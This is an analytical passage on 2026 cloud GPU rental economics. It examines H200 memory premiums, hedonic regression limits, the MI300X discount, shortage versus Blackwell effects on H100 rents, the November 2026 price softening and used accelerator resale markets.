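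At the other extreme, an H200 cost 2.33 times as much as an H100 in the November figures. The H200 was $6.88, while two H100s would have cost $5.90. Two H100s have more memory and more total bandwidth than an H200, and twice the arithmetic speed, so a customer who could split the work between two chips should have preferred them. A premium above 100% therefore suggests that customers could not split the work, could not get the H100s, or were paying for something other than memory. The H200's price had also risen 14.7% in a week.

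The high H200 price is probably not a misprint. Bettors on a prediction market listed by Macro Markets gave a 67% chance that the H200's average price in December 2026 would be above $6.00. This is only weak confirmation, because the bets may depend on the same index.

The premium also seems to shrink as rentals get longer. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) includes estimated prices for contracts of up to five years. The five-year price is 59.8% of the one-month price for the H100 but 43.7% for the H200. If the H200 costs 39% more than the H100 for one month, it would cost 29% more on a one-year contract and about 2% more on a five-year one.

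Those estimates need some caution, because Ornn describes them as its analysts' indicators and nobody is obliged to trade at them. They also imply that in the fourth and fifth years an H200 would rent for slightly less than an H100, although it is at least as good at everything. A one-month premium of 42% or more would remove this contradiction, so the contradiction may arise only because the prices are dated a few weeks apart. Even so, Ornn's analysts expect most of the H200's premium to disappear, perhaps because they think H200s are temporarily scarce or because they expect newer chips to make large memories common.

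### Capacity or bandwidth?

The price per gigabyte in the table is a convenient way to express the premium, but it does not mean that customers pay that much for a gigabyte. The H200 has 61 GB more capacity and 1.45 TB/s more bandwidth. If *c* is the value of a gigabyte and *b* the value of a terabyte per second, Ornn's September prices give

$1.28 = 61*c* + 1.45*b*

This is one equation with two unknowns. Customers could be paying the $1.28 for capacity alone, at 2.1 cents an hour per gigabyte; for bandwidth alone, at 88 cents an hour per terabyte per second; or for both, for example at 1 cent and 46 cents. More price data for the same two chips would make the $1.28 more precise but wouldn't show how to divide it between capacity and bandwidth.

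The memory in the B300 pair differs only in capacity, so in principle the price difference should equal what buyers pay for the extra gigabytes. On November 28 the B300 cost $1.33 more and had 88 GB more memory, which works out to 1.5 cents per gigabyte. The figure was 2.7 cents the week before, and both figures include whatever customers paid for the B300's faster FP4 arithmetic and networking.

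The cost of memory is also an unreliable measure of what buyers will pay for it. According to IntuitionLabs, high-bandwidth memory makes up 30% to 40% of the cost of building an accelerator, up from less than 20% two generations earlier. Chip makers would hardly spend that much on memory if customers did not value it. But in the short run, rents depend on what customers will pay, not on what the memory cost. Over a longer period, a premium well above the cost of the memory would encourage makers to build chips with more of it, and the premium would fall.

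### Why the premium comes in steps

Extra memory is worth a great deal to a customer whose work almost fits on a server, but nothing if the work already fits. DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, takes up 671 GB at eight bits per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, 31 GB too little, while one with eight H200s has 1,128 GB. A customer running the model therefore needs either one H200 server or two H100 servers.

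At Ornn's September prices, the 16 H100s would cost $52.48 an hour and the eight H200s $36.48. A customer without enough users to keep 16 chips busy would be willing to pay up to $6.56 an hour for each H200, a 100% premium over the H100, and could reasonably pay more if the slower links between servers are a problem. If someone releases a good four-bit version of the model, though, it would take up about 336 GB and fit easily on one H100 server, so the H200s would lose much of their premium.

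Longer contexts and more simultaneous users work in a similar way. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, another open model, fills about 71 GB at eight bits per parameter, which leaves 9 GB on an H100 and 70 GB on an H200. For every token in a conversation, the model also stores two lists of 128 numbers for each of eight "heads" in each of 80 layers. At two bytes per number, that is

2 × 128 × 8 × 80 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB per token

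A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 2.6 GB, so the H100 has room for three and the H200 for 26. At 32,000 tokens, a conversation takes 10.5 GB, so the H100 has room for none and the H200 for six.

With 8,000-token conversations, the H100 reads its 79 GB of parameters and conversations in about 24 milliseconds and produces three tokens, while the H200 reads 139 GB in about 29 milliseconds and produces 26. The H200 therefore produces about seven times as many tokens per second. But customers can spread one copy of the model over several chips, which leaves more room for conversations on each. The following table repeats the calculation for larger groups of chips. It ignores the time that chips spend communicating and the memory that other software uses.

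| Chips sharing one copy | Tokens per second per H100 | Tokens per second per H200 | H200 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 900 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 700 | 1,370 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 990 | 1,600 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1,140 | 1,720 | 1.5 |

As the number of chips grows, the advantage falls toward 1.43, the ratio of the two bandwidths. The parameters then take up very little of each chip's memory, and output depends on how fast the chips can read the conversations. So capacity is worth a lot to a customer with one chip and very little to one with a large, well-run cluster, even if they serve the same model.

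Measurements can show an even smaller advantage. Ornn calculates that, at its rents for September 1, 2026, generating a million tokens with Llama 2 70B cost 32 cents on an H200 and 26 cents on an H100, with both chips fully used. If the H200 rented for 39% more, as it did six days later, it was only about 13% faster, far less than the 90% NVIDIA advertised. The benchmark behind Ornn's figures uses short texts, so conversations take up less memory and arithmetic speed matters more.

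A customer with this kind of work should rent the H100. The customers who set the H200's price presumably were processing longer texts or running larger models, or could not find enough H100s.

### The B200's price in spring 2026

Prices sometimes move sharply when customers seem to want more memory. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) wrote that Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, while its premium over the H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80. Tunguz linked the rise to new AI models and argued that the long context window of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed memory that only Blackwell chips like the B200 could provide. Tunguz also acknowledged that supply shocks matter.

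The two increases cover different periods. The $0.28 gap dates from November 2025, when a large increase in supply had pushed the B200's price down. The gap started to widen again in February, so it was probably larger than $0.28 in early March.

The figures still allow a rough test. With the B200 at $4.95 and a gap of $1.80, the H200 cost $3.15. If the gap had still been $0.28 in early March, the H200 would have cost $2.03 then, and its price rose 55%. The ratio of the B200's price to the H200's rose from 1.14 to 1.57, or by 38%. Together these make up the B200's increase:

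1.55 × 1.38 ≈ 2.14

So, in proportional terms, the H200 shared more than half of the increase. If the gap in March was wider than $0.28, the shared part was even larger.

A general shortage is the obvious explanation for the part of the increase that these chips share. SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. The H100, which has the least memory of these chips, followed a similar path. 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026), citing the venture capital firm a16z, reports that H100 and B200 rents both fell to about 23% below their January level in early 2026 and rebounded strongly in April and May. Recovering from a 23% fall takes a 30% rise, so measuring from the low point makes the increase look larger. An earlier post by Tunguz gives a Blackwell price of $2.75 for mid-February, and the rise from that price to $4.95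 is 80% instead of 114%.

Demand for memory capacity could still explain why the B200's rental price rose more than the H200's, but so could the B200's other advantages. It has 2.3 times the H200's arithmetic speed and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth, but only 1.3 times its memory capacity. In Ornn's calculations for September, the B200 generated text with Llama 2 70B at half the H200's cost per token, even though it rented for almost 50% more. At the November 2025 rental price ratio of about 1.1 or 1.2, its cost per token would have been even lower relative to the H200's. Customers who noticed would have bid up its price whether or not they needed the extra capacity.

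The timing does not fit well either. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, around the end of the six weeks, so it could have caused the rise only if customers prepared for it in advance. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but Blackwell prices then seem to have fallen, from $2.75 to $2.31, if both of Tunguz's posts use the same index. A customer who rents a few B200s cannot run GPT-5.5 on them, because OpenAI does not release its parameters. OpenAI could have affected the market by renting large amounts of capacity itself, but that would look much like any other shortage.

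Comparing the H200 with the H100 would be a cleaner test, because the two have the same arithmetic speed but the H200 has more memory. If customers suddenly wanted memory, the H200 should have become more expensive relative to the H100. The premiums of 9% to 33% in CCIR's data for April 26 do not look unusually high, though confirming this would require figures from the same index for early March. The a16z figures show H200 rents rising 143% between January and October, compared with 111% for the B200, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers needed memory that only Blackwell could provide. Memory demand may have contributed to the spring increase, but the evidence for it is weak.

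### Hedonic regression

Matched pairs use only a few of the available prices. A hedonic regression tries to use all of them by splitting a product's price into implied prices for its characteristics. Economists developed the method for goods that improve quickly, such as computers, where they used characteristics like clock speed, memory and disk storage. For accelerators, the equation could be

ln(price) = *a* + *f* ln(FLOP/s) + *c* ln(capacity) + *b* ln(bandwidth) + *d*(date) + error

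Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *d* takes a separate value for each month so that general price changes do not affect the other terms. Fitting the regression finds the values that minimize the errors. Because of the logarithms, *c* describes a proportional effect. If *c* is 0.3, doubling the capacity multiplies the price by 2 to the power of 0.3, a 23% increase.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied the method to AI models sold by the token to measure price changes at constant quality. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly between January 2025 and July 2026, but the price for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year. That estimate comes from the monthly values. When measuring the memory premium, the monthly values only remove general price changes, and the estimate comes from *c* and *b*.

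A matched pair is a special case of the same equation. Subtracting the H100's equation from the H200's removes the date and the arithmetic speed, which are the same for both, and (apart from the errors) leaves

ln(price ratio) = 0.57*c* + 0.36*b*

The A100 pair would supply a second equation, with 0.69*c* + 0.27*b* on the right. Two equations are enough to find both unknowns, but small changes in the premiums change the results a lot. Suppose the H200 costs 30% more than the H100 and the larger A100 costs 25% more than the smaller one. Then doubling the capacity adds 7% to the price and doubling the bandwidth adds 49%. If the A100 premium is 30% instead, those figures become 18% and 27%. An error of five percentage points would not be unusual, given how much premiums vary between indexes.

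A regression on more chips has the same problem, because their characteristics rise together. Across the A100 80GB, H100, H200, B200 and B300, the logarithms of arithmetic speed and bandwidth have a correlation of 0.97, and those of capacity and bandwidth have a correlation of 0.92. A correlation of 1 would mean an exact straight-line relationship. The regression can therefore show that the newer chips cost more, but it provides almost no evidence of which improvement customers are paying for.

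Collecting more quotes for the same chips does not help much. Ten thousand H200 prices are all for chips with the same 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. If H200s are scarce, all of those prices are high together, and the regression attributes the effect to memory. Treating the quotes as independent then produces a small margin of error around the wrong answer. In a similar case recounted by Zhu, Coyle and Nguyen had too few observations for a hedonic regression of Amazon's cloud prices in 2018, so they divided the prices by a measure of performance instead.

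Even a large dataset can give unstable results. Zhu had 21,024 prices for 3,208 AI models and measured the models' quality with benchmarks. Removing six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, but the estimated fall in prices became much slower under two of the three methods for handling measurement error. A regression can therefore rank products correctly and still be wrong about how much an improvement, such as extra memory, adds to the price.

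The most useful extra data would come from chips with unusual combinations of characteristics, such as graphics cards with GDDR, a cheaper type of memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers 102 NVIDIA chips, 55 of which use GDDR. These have up to 96 GB of memory, more than an H100, but at most 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, less than half the H100's. They also tend to lack the H100's fast links to other chips, so the regression would need a term for those as well. The H20 is another unusual chip, but export controls affect its price.

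Purchase prices could extend the comparison to older chips, though *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* has per-dollar figures for only 68 of its 102 chips, and only 27 of those use high-bandwidth memory. Better rental data would include one provider's prices for several chips over many months, the number of chips rented, and some information about what customers use them for. One could then check whether customers with large models pay a higher premium for the H200, as we would expect if they are paying for memory capacity.

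Billing customers for the resources they use might eventually reveal more. The scheme from McDougall and colleagues charges separately for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and traffic between chips. But they assume that each makes up the same share of the average bill, so the rates are not evidence of what customers value. The scheme also has no charge for memory capacity.

### The MI300X

AMD's MI300X has 1.3 times the H100's peak speed, 2.4 times its memory capacity and 1.6 times its memory bandwidth. If customers paid for memory at the rates that NVIDIA's chips suggest, the MI300X would cost at least 1.4 times as much as the H100 under both versions of the two-equation example above, even before counting its faster arithmetic. In Sarı's medians for November 2026, it cost 0.74 times as much, or about half the predicted minimum.

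Median prices show a discount on the MI300X, and they are better for this comparison than minimum prices, which seem to show none. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour in July, while the cheapest MI300X actually available on demand in mid-2026 cost $2.59. The lowest prices on GPUTable are proportionally further apart, at $1.11 for the MI300X and an implausible $0.158 for the H100 SXM. A minimum depends on how many listings there are. Among hundreds of H100 listings, a few will probably be errors, leftovers or very poor machines, whereas the cheapest of a handful of MI300X listings is more likely to be an ordinary one.

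Software is the most likely reason for the discount, since developers wrote most AI programs for NVIDIA's chips first. Programs may run more slowly than the specifications suggest, which reduces the value of every hour. Customers may also have to spend time adapting their programs, though only once. That work would matter much more to someone renting for an afternoon than to someone renting for a year, so it should make the discount smaller on long rentals. In Sarı's data, the discount was about the same with and without a commitment. This points toward slower programs as the reason, although medians from different providers are not strong evidence.

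The supply of MI300Xs also affects their price, and its effect is hard to separate from that of software. If only a few customers can use AMD's chips, even a modest supply is enough to meet their demand and push the price down. The shortage of 2026 should have provided a test. When NVIDIA chips sold out, customers who could use either brand would have turned to AMD, and the MI300X's price should have risen toward the H100's or past it. But little data is available to check this. In SemiAnalysis's table of current prices, the MI300 entry dates from November 2025, while the H200 and B200 entries date from April 2026.

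Thin trading certainly makes the MI300X's price less reliable. On December 3, 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed one at Runpod for $0.50 an hour, 79% below the chip's median price. Runpod also listed a version of the H200 for $0.50, 86% below its median, so neither price seems to reflect a careful estimate of the chip's worth. One such listing can distort an average when there are few others. But this noise should make prices too high about as often as too low. It can explain why estimates of the discount differ, but probably not why the median is so low.

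The MI300X can also distort a hedonic regression. If arithmetic speed is ignored, and *c* and *b* are solved for using an H200 priced at 1.3 times an H100 and an MI300X priced at 0.74 times, the equations fit perfectly but imply that doubling a chip's memory capacity would reduce its price by 94%. The usual remedy is to add a term for AMD chips, which captures the effect of software and anything else they share. But with only one AMD chip in the data, that term absorbs the chip's entire price difference, so the chip adds nothing to the estimate for memory.

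Adding AMD's MI325X to the comparison would help, because it has the same peak speed as the MI300X but a third more memory capacity and 13% more bandwidth. The lowest prices on GPUTable are $2.88 for the MI325X and $1.11 for the MI300X, a ratio of 2.6, which is far too high for such a small upgrade. Prices from a provider that rented out both chips on the same terms would give a much better estimate, and the weakness of AMD's software would largely cancel out because both chips run it.

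## Telling the effect of a new chip generation from that of a shortage

An H100 does the same work today as it did in 2023, but its rent had fallen by about half by late 2025 and then started to rise. A better chip tends to lower the rents of older ones because it makes each unit of work cheaper, while a shortage raises them. Both can happen at once, so a rising H100 rent doesn't prove that the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, put no downward pressure on it.

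### What a new chip does to an old one's rent

Suppose customers only want tokens and don't care which chip generates them. The price ratio then settles at the ratio of the two chips' outputs, so

old rent = new rent × (old output ÷ new output)

Suppose an old chip generates 10 million tokens an hour and rents for $3.00 an hour, so that a million tokens cost 30 cents. A new chip generates 30 million tokens an hour. The first few on the market can rent for up to $9.00, because a million tokens still cost 30 cents at that rate. The old chip still rents for $3.00, since a handful of new chips adds very little to total output.

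If the new chip costs its owner $4.50 an hour, including the purchase, interest and running costs, then renting it out at $9.00 is very profitable. Companies therefore buy more of the new chips, and the extra output pushes down the price of tokens. This continues until the new chip rents for $4.50 and a million tokens cost 15 cents. The old chip then rents for $4.50 × (10 ÷ 30) = $1.50, half its earlier rent. The drop came from the number of new chips rather than from their launch.

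Once an owner has bought a chip, its purchase price doesn't affect whether it is worth running. If power, cooling and upkeep cost 40 cents an hour, it still makes sense to rent the old chip out at $1.50. But suppose a later generation produces 150 million tokens an hour for $5.25, or 3.5 cents per million. At that price the old chip, which produces 10 million tokens an hour, earns 35 cents an hour. That is less than it costs to run, so the owner retires it. Where power is scarce, the owner could retire it sooner, because a newer chip could earn more from the same electricity.

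The output ratio varies a lot between customers. In *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, 龙 reports an estimate from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, that Blackwell performs about 30 times as well as Hopper in the best-optimized deployments. If every customer could achieve that, an H100 would have rented for about 32 cents on November 28, 2026, when a B200 cost $9.52. But according to EconoTimes, it rented for $2.95, a price ratio of 3.2. Customers evidently gain much less than thirtyfold from the newer chip. SemiAnalysis notes that some large models run best on the newest systems, while H100s can offer the best price performance for training.

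### What a shortage does

A shortage raises the value of every token. If demand jumps and the price of a million tokens rises from 15 to 24 cents, the old chip's rent rises from $1.50 to $2.40 and the new chip's from $4.50 to $7.20. Both rents are 60% higher, and the ratio between them is still 3.0.

The ratio can change if the chips are imperfect substitutes. Suppose the extra demand is for a model that needs more memory than the old chip has. Customers then compete only for the new chip, and only its rent rises. Slow price changes can have a similar effect for a while. If providers reprice the new chip every week but leave the old one at $1.50 for months, the measured ratio is 4.8 until they reprice the old one.

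A constant ratio does not prove that there is a shortage, though. Adding more new chips also leaves the ratio unchanged, because it lowers both rents by the same percentage. To separate the two effects, one also needs to know what the new chip costs to provide:

old rent = (hourly cost of new chip × old output ÷ new output) × (new rent ÷ hourly cost of new chip)

The first bracketed term is what the old chip would earn if new chips were plentiful, and the second is the markup due to the shortage. In the example, $1.50 × 1.6 = $2.40.

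Cost data allows a rough estimate of the shortage's effect on rental prices. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of building AI data centers, spread over five years, at $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt per year. At 480 chips per megawatt, that is $2.05 to $2.71 per chip-hour before interest and running costs. If the full cost is about $4, CoreWeave charges about 2.4 times that for contracts of three to six months, or roughly $9.50. With the same markup, an H100's rental price would fall from $2.95 to about $1.25 per hour if the shortage ended. The true figure could be quite different, because the H100 may not share the whole markup.

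### The H100's fall from 2023 to 2025

The table shows SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 and the middle half of its surveyed prices for one-year contracts, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | Composite | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | — | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
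| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | — | 2.10–2.70 |

The composite fell 58% between late 2023 and July 2025. The midpoint of the one-year range fell 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025.

Most of the fall happened before customers could rent many Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's first quarter of volume Blackwell sales, which totaled $11 billion, ended in January 2025, and data centers then needed time to install the hardware. By the fourth quarter of 2024, 71% of the composite's fall in dollar terms had already happened, as had 78% of the one-year midpoint's.

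Blackwell could have affected the price of one-year contracts before it arrived. NVIDIA announced it in March 2024, and a customer signing a contract that December would have expected better chips to be available for much of the term. But on-demand rents also fell, from $3.90 in the second quarter of 2024 to about $3.00 in the fourth. Expectations can't be the main explanation for that drop, because on-demand customers have no reason to pay less today when a better chip arrives next year.

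The growing supply of H100s and other Hopper chips is a much better explanation for the fall in H100 rents. NVIDIA's data-center revenue rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending in April 2023 to $30.8 billion in the quarter ending in October 2024, with almost none of it from Blackwell. These figures include networking and other chips, so they are only a rough guide to the number of H100s. Still, sales rose about sevenfold while rents fell, so supply must have grown faster than demand at the old price. The H200, which reached customers during 2024, gave the H100 more competition. The H100's rent was also unusually high to begin with because of the shortage in 2023.

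If Blackwell caused the whole decline in one-year rents after 2024, it accounts for 30 cents of the $1.35 drop. That is probably close to the upper limit of its direct effect. The midpoint stayed at $1.95 throughout the first half of 2025, while Blackwell deliveries were growing, and began to slip only after that.

The effect looks larger in the composite, which fell by another $1.12 after 2024. But almost half of that decline came between the second quarter and July 2025, just after Amazon cut its H100 prices by about 44%. The composite gives hyperscalers extra weight, so Amazon's cut alone could have caused much of the drop in that period. Amazon may, however, have been responding to Blackwell.

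Blackwell was also cheap at the time. In November 2025, the B200's premium over the H200 was 10% to 20%, much smaller than it should have been by the formula. The glut of B200s that month and software that was not yet ready for them could explain the difference.

### The reversal of 2026

SemiAnalysis reports that most of the industry expected rents for Hopper chips to drop considerably as Blackwell spread, since the newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Instead, demand for H100s held firm in late 2025. One-year contracts passed $2 an hour by late January 2026 and reached a midpoint of $2.35 in March. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had first agreed two or three years earlier.

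Rents kept rising after that. Ornn's H100 price was $3.28 in early September, and even the A100, which is a generation older, cost more than it had in January. On NVIDIA's earnings call of November 17, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that customers were renewing Hopper chips on multi-year contracts at up to twice the original price. She added that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch, according to the translated transcript in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

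"Up to twice" describes the most extreme renewals, and NVIDIA benefits from showing that its old chips hold their value. Doubling a typical one-year H100 rate from mid-2025 would give about $3.90, well above the short-term H100 rate of $2.95 in late November 2026. The contracts that doubled were therefore probably for H200s or had unusually low original rates.

SemiAnalysis attributes much of the demand to AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks and use far more tokens than a chatbot. According to NVIDIA, agents accounted for about 80% of all tokens by November. Image and video generation and the spread of open models also contributed. The annualized revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter in early 2026, so at least some of the new demand came from paying customers.

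Supply was tightening at the same time. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of computer memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the memory cost them, and some data-center operators delayed or abandoned projects. More expensive memory raises the rent of an existing H100 only by reducing the number of new chips that compete with it, since it doesn't make the H100 cost more to run. AI labs also kept renewing their leases on old clusters, which prevented those chips from returning to the market.

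Demand probably explains the jump at the start of the year. Customers took up most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February, whereas a drop in server orders in January would have reduced supply only months later. High server prices better explain why the shortage lasted.

Token prices seem to contradict this account, because they fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes from this that AI companies' costs and revenues were diverging. The B200's rent rose 48% between late August and late November, according to Ornn's data, while Anthropic's average token price fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. For token sales to cover the same share of the rent, each B200 would have to generate 2.9 times as many tokens per hour as before.

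That is more plausible than it sounds. Patel estimates that the cost of running models of equal quality falls about 60-fold a year, or 2.8-fold every three months. But part of that fall comes from newer hardware, and an existing B200 gains only from better software and more efficient models. Some of the divergence therefore probably reflects lower profits. Either way, the price of a token is a poor guide to the value of an hour on a chip unless one also knows how many tokens the chip generates in that hour.

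### Which chips shared in the autumn rise?

Comparing several chips over the same period gives a better idea of what was scarce. The B200 and H200 prices below and the H100's September price come from Ornn. The H100's November price comes from the index that EconoTimes quotes without naming.

| Chip | Early September 2026 | Late November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $6.38 | $9.07 | +42% |
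| H200 | $4.56 | $6.53 | +43% |
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.95 | −10% |

The prices of the B200 and H200 rose almost exactly in step, and the ratio between them stayed at about 1.4. A shortage of two chips that customers treat as substitutes would be expected to produce this pattern. If Blackwell had been making Hopper obsolete during these months, the H200's price should have fallen relative to the B200's.

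The H100 fell behind, and the likely cause is its smaller memory, the main difference from the H200. A change of index could explain some of the gap, but only a very large mismatch between the indexes could explain all of it.

### How wrong was the forward curve?

A forward curve gives the prices that current contracts imply for future dates. If a 12-month contract costs $4.00 an hour and a 24-month contract costs $3.60, the implied price for the second year is $3.20, because the two years must average $3.60. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026) describes such a curve, which Silicon Data builds from rental data for the A100, H100 and B200. The company presents the implied rates as the industry's collective expectation of future on-demand prices.

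In November 2025, the curve implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 a year later. Silicon Data's index was $7.21 when that date arrived, 84% above the forecast. SemiAnalysis' index was lower, at $6.62, but still 69% above the forecast. Silicon Data did not publish the curve until April 2026, so few customers could have relied on the November 2025 figure.

The miss could have occurred because market participants expected a new generation to push rents down and got a shortage instead. But discounts on long contracts also bias implied rates downward. Suppose everyone expects on-demand rents to stay at $4.00, and providers offer 10% off two-year contracts to avoid having idle chips. The 24-month rate is then $3.60, and the curve implies $3.20 for the second year even though nobody expects rents to fall. Part of the gap between $3.91 and $7.21 may therefore reflect such discounts rather than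 a mistaken forecast.

### A diagnostic

One price series is not enough to identify the cause of a change in rents. Price levels, price ratios, utilization and contract lengths can each rule out some explanations, so it is best to check them together.

| Cause | Rent levels | Ratio of new to old | Utilization | Contract lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New generation arrives in volume | Fall for old and new chips | Steady for close substitutes; rises if new work needs the new chip | Old chips go idle first if their owners are slow to cut rents | Long contracts for old chips fall early, in anticipation |
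| More of the old chip | Fall, most of all for that chip | Steady for close substitutes; rises otherwise | High once rents have adjusted | Short rents fall as the chips come online |
| General shortage | Rise for all chips | Steady, after any delay in repricing | Full for all chips | Short rents rise more than long ones, if customers expect relief |
| Shortage of one chip | Rise mainly for that chip | Moves in favor of that chip | Full for that chip, slack elsewhere | Short rents for that chip rise most |
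| Weaker demand | Fall for all chips | Steady, after any delay in repricing | Falls across the market | Short rents usually fall first |

A larger supply of the old chip and the arrival of a new generation can have the same effect on prices, because both add computing output. Shipment figures distinguish the two in 2024. Weaker demand and extra supply also both lower rents, but customers use fewer chips when demand weakens and more when supply grows.

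Posted on-demand rents can stay flat through a shortage, so SemiAnalysis considers utilization the best frequently updated indicator of demand in the on-demand market.

### The softening of November 2026

On November 24, SemiAnalysis told its institutional clients that it was "starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown" (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Its main example was SpaceX, which merged with xAI and now rents out large AI data centers. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), the fullest public account of the note, reports that SpaceX had cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic was also giving up about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new customers for early 2027 at around $5 an hour.

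Several outlets carried the story, including 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), but they all relied on the same note, so their agreement does not independently confirm the cuts.

SpaceX's price cut of up to 35% overstates the change in the market. Its old rate was far above the $9.07 that Ornn recorded for a B200 that week, and its new rate is roughly what it already charged Anthropic and Google for much larger blocks. Small customers had been paying a premium because they had few alternatives, and the cut removed most of that premium. The H200 offer is 23% below Ornn's current price of $6.53, but the two prices aren't directly comparable because the offer is for an enormous cluster to be delivered in 2027.

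Broader data also shows a decline, though a smaller one. By November 23, Ornn's prices had fallen from their autumn peaks by 24% for the B300, 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200. SemiAnalysis then reported that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 (a version that comes with NVIDIA's own processors) fell 10% in November. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) describes this as the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts.

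Rents remained much higher than in the summer. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives Ornn's B200 price in early December as $8.92, up 40% in three months. SemiAnalysis's figure rose 20% over the same period. An Ornn executive called the recent drop in on-demand prices a one-time dip after a new US rule on remote access to chips.

SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to new supply. For most of 2026, five-year contracts had taken up nearly all new chips, leaving so few for shorter rentals that prices were distorted. An NVIDIA program with several smaller cloud companies is now adding more than 600 megawatts, enough for about 290,000 GB300s, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis estimates that the remote-access rule freed another 300 megawatts, while the head of one neocloud estimates perhaps a gigawatt. Buyers can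 now reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027, which would have been very difficult in the spring.

Some evidence also suggests weaker demand. Ramp, which manages spending for tens of thousands of US companies, found that its customers' spending on tokens rose 42% in July but only 1.5% in August and September combined, and 1.65% in October. Growth then recovered somewhat, and in the week to November 15 spending was 12% higher than a month earlier, with usage up 27% and prices down 11%. This data covers business customers rather than everyone who rents chips, but a long slowdown in their spending would eventually reduce what AI companies can pay for computing.

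Kress said on November 17 that every hyperscaler and neocloud NVIDIA serves was using its chips at full capacity, while brokers in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described AI startups with more capacity than they needed. Both could be true, because a provider counts a chip as rented even if the customer is trying to sublet it. Spare capacity therefore appears in sublet offers before it appears in the provider's figures.

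Musk responded that the market had split in two. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. SpaceX rents out GPUs, so it has an obvious interest in saying this. But Musk also wanted to rent GB300s for SpaceX's own Grok models and would consider only chips that were already running, 凤凰网 reports. SpaceX is adding gigawatts of capacity and still wants more immediately, so it presumably expects the shortage to ease later but does not think it is over yet.

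The November data fits an easing shortage better than the arrival of a new generation. Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell, earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume sales, so it will add a lot of output once data centers install it. But if Rubin were already making older chips obsolete, the H200's price should have fallen at least as much as the B300's. Instead the B300, the newest of the three chips, fell furthest from its peak, which suggests that customers had been paying extra because B300s in particular were hard to get. Rubin may still be affecting contracts that run through 2027. Comparing one-year and three-year rents for the H200 and B300 would test this. Expectations about Rubin should lower the three-year rents first, while extra capacity now should mainly lower the one-year rents.

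## Reading resale prices of used accelerators

The price of a three-year rental contract reflects what customers expect over three years, but someone who buys a used accelerator pays for all the work it can still do. Resale prices are therefore the most direct evidence of how quickly accelerators lose value, though they are harder to collect than rents and easier to misread.

### Who sells, and what changes hands

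*Used GPUs for AI*, Philpot's survey of the market, reports that most used accelerators come from hyperscalers replacing older fleets. Companies that have shut down AI projects also sell them, as do some Bitcoin miners. The main buyers are neoclouds. Research groups and smaller companies buy used chips too, because they can't afford new ones or can't wait for them.

Large owners often sell through asset-disposal firms, which test and resell equipment in bulk. Refurbishers such as Alta Technologies inspect each unit and add a limited warranty. Brokers and marketplaces match buyers with sellers. Compute Exchange, which has the same chief executive as Silicon Data, opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), buyers describe what they want and the company finds a supplier,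 and requests range from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. Individuals sell single cards on eBay, Reddit and hardware forums.

These channels charge different prices partly because they sell different things. Philpot puts the price of refurbished H100s 15 to 25 percentage points above that of used ones. If those are percentages of the new price, a buyer pays an extra $4,800 to $8,000 for testing and a warranty on a chip that cost $32,000 new.

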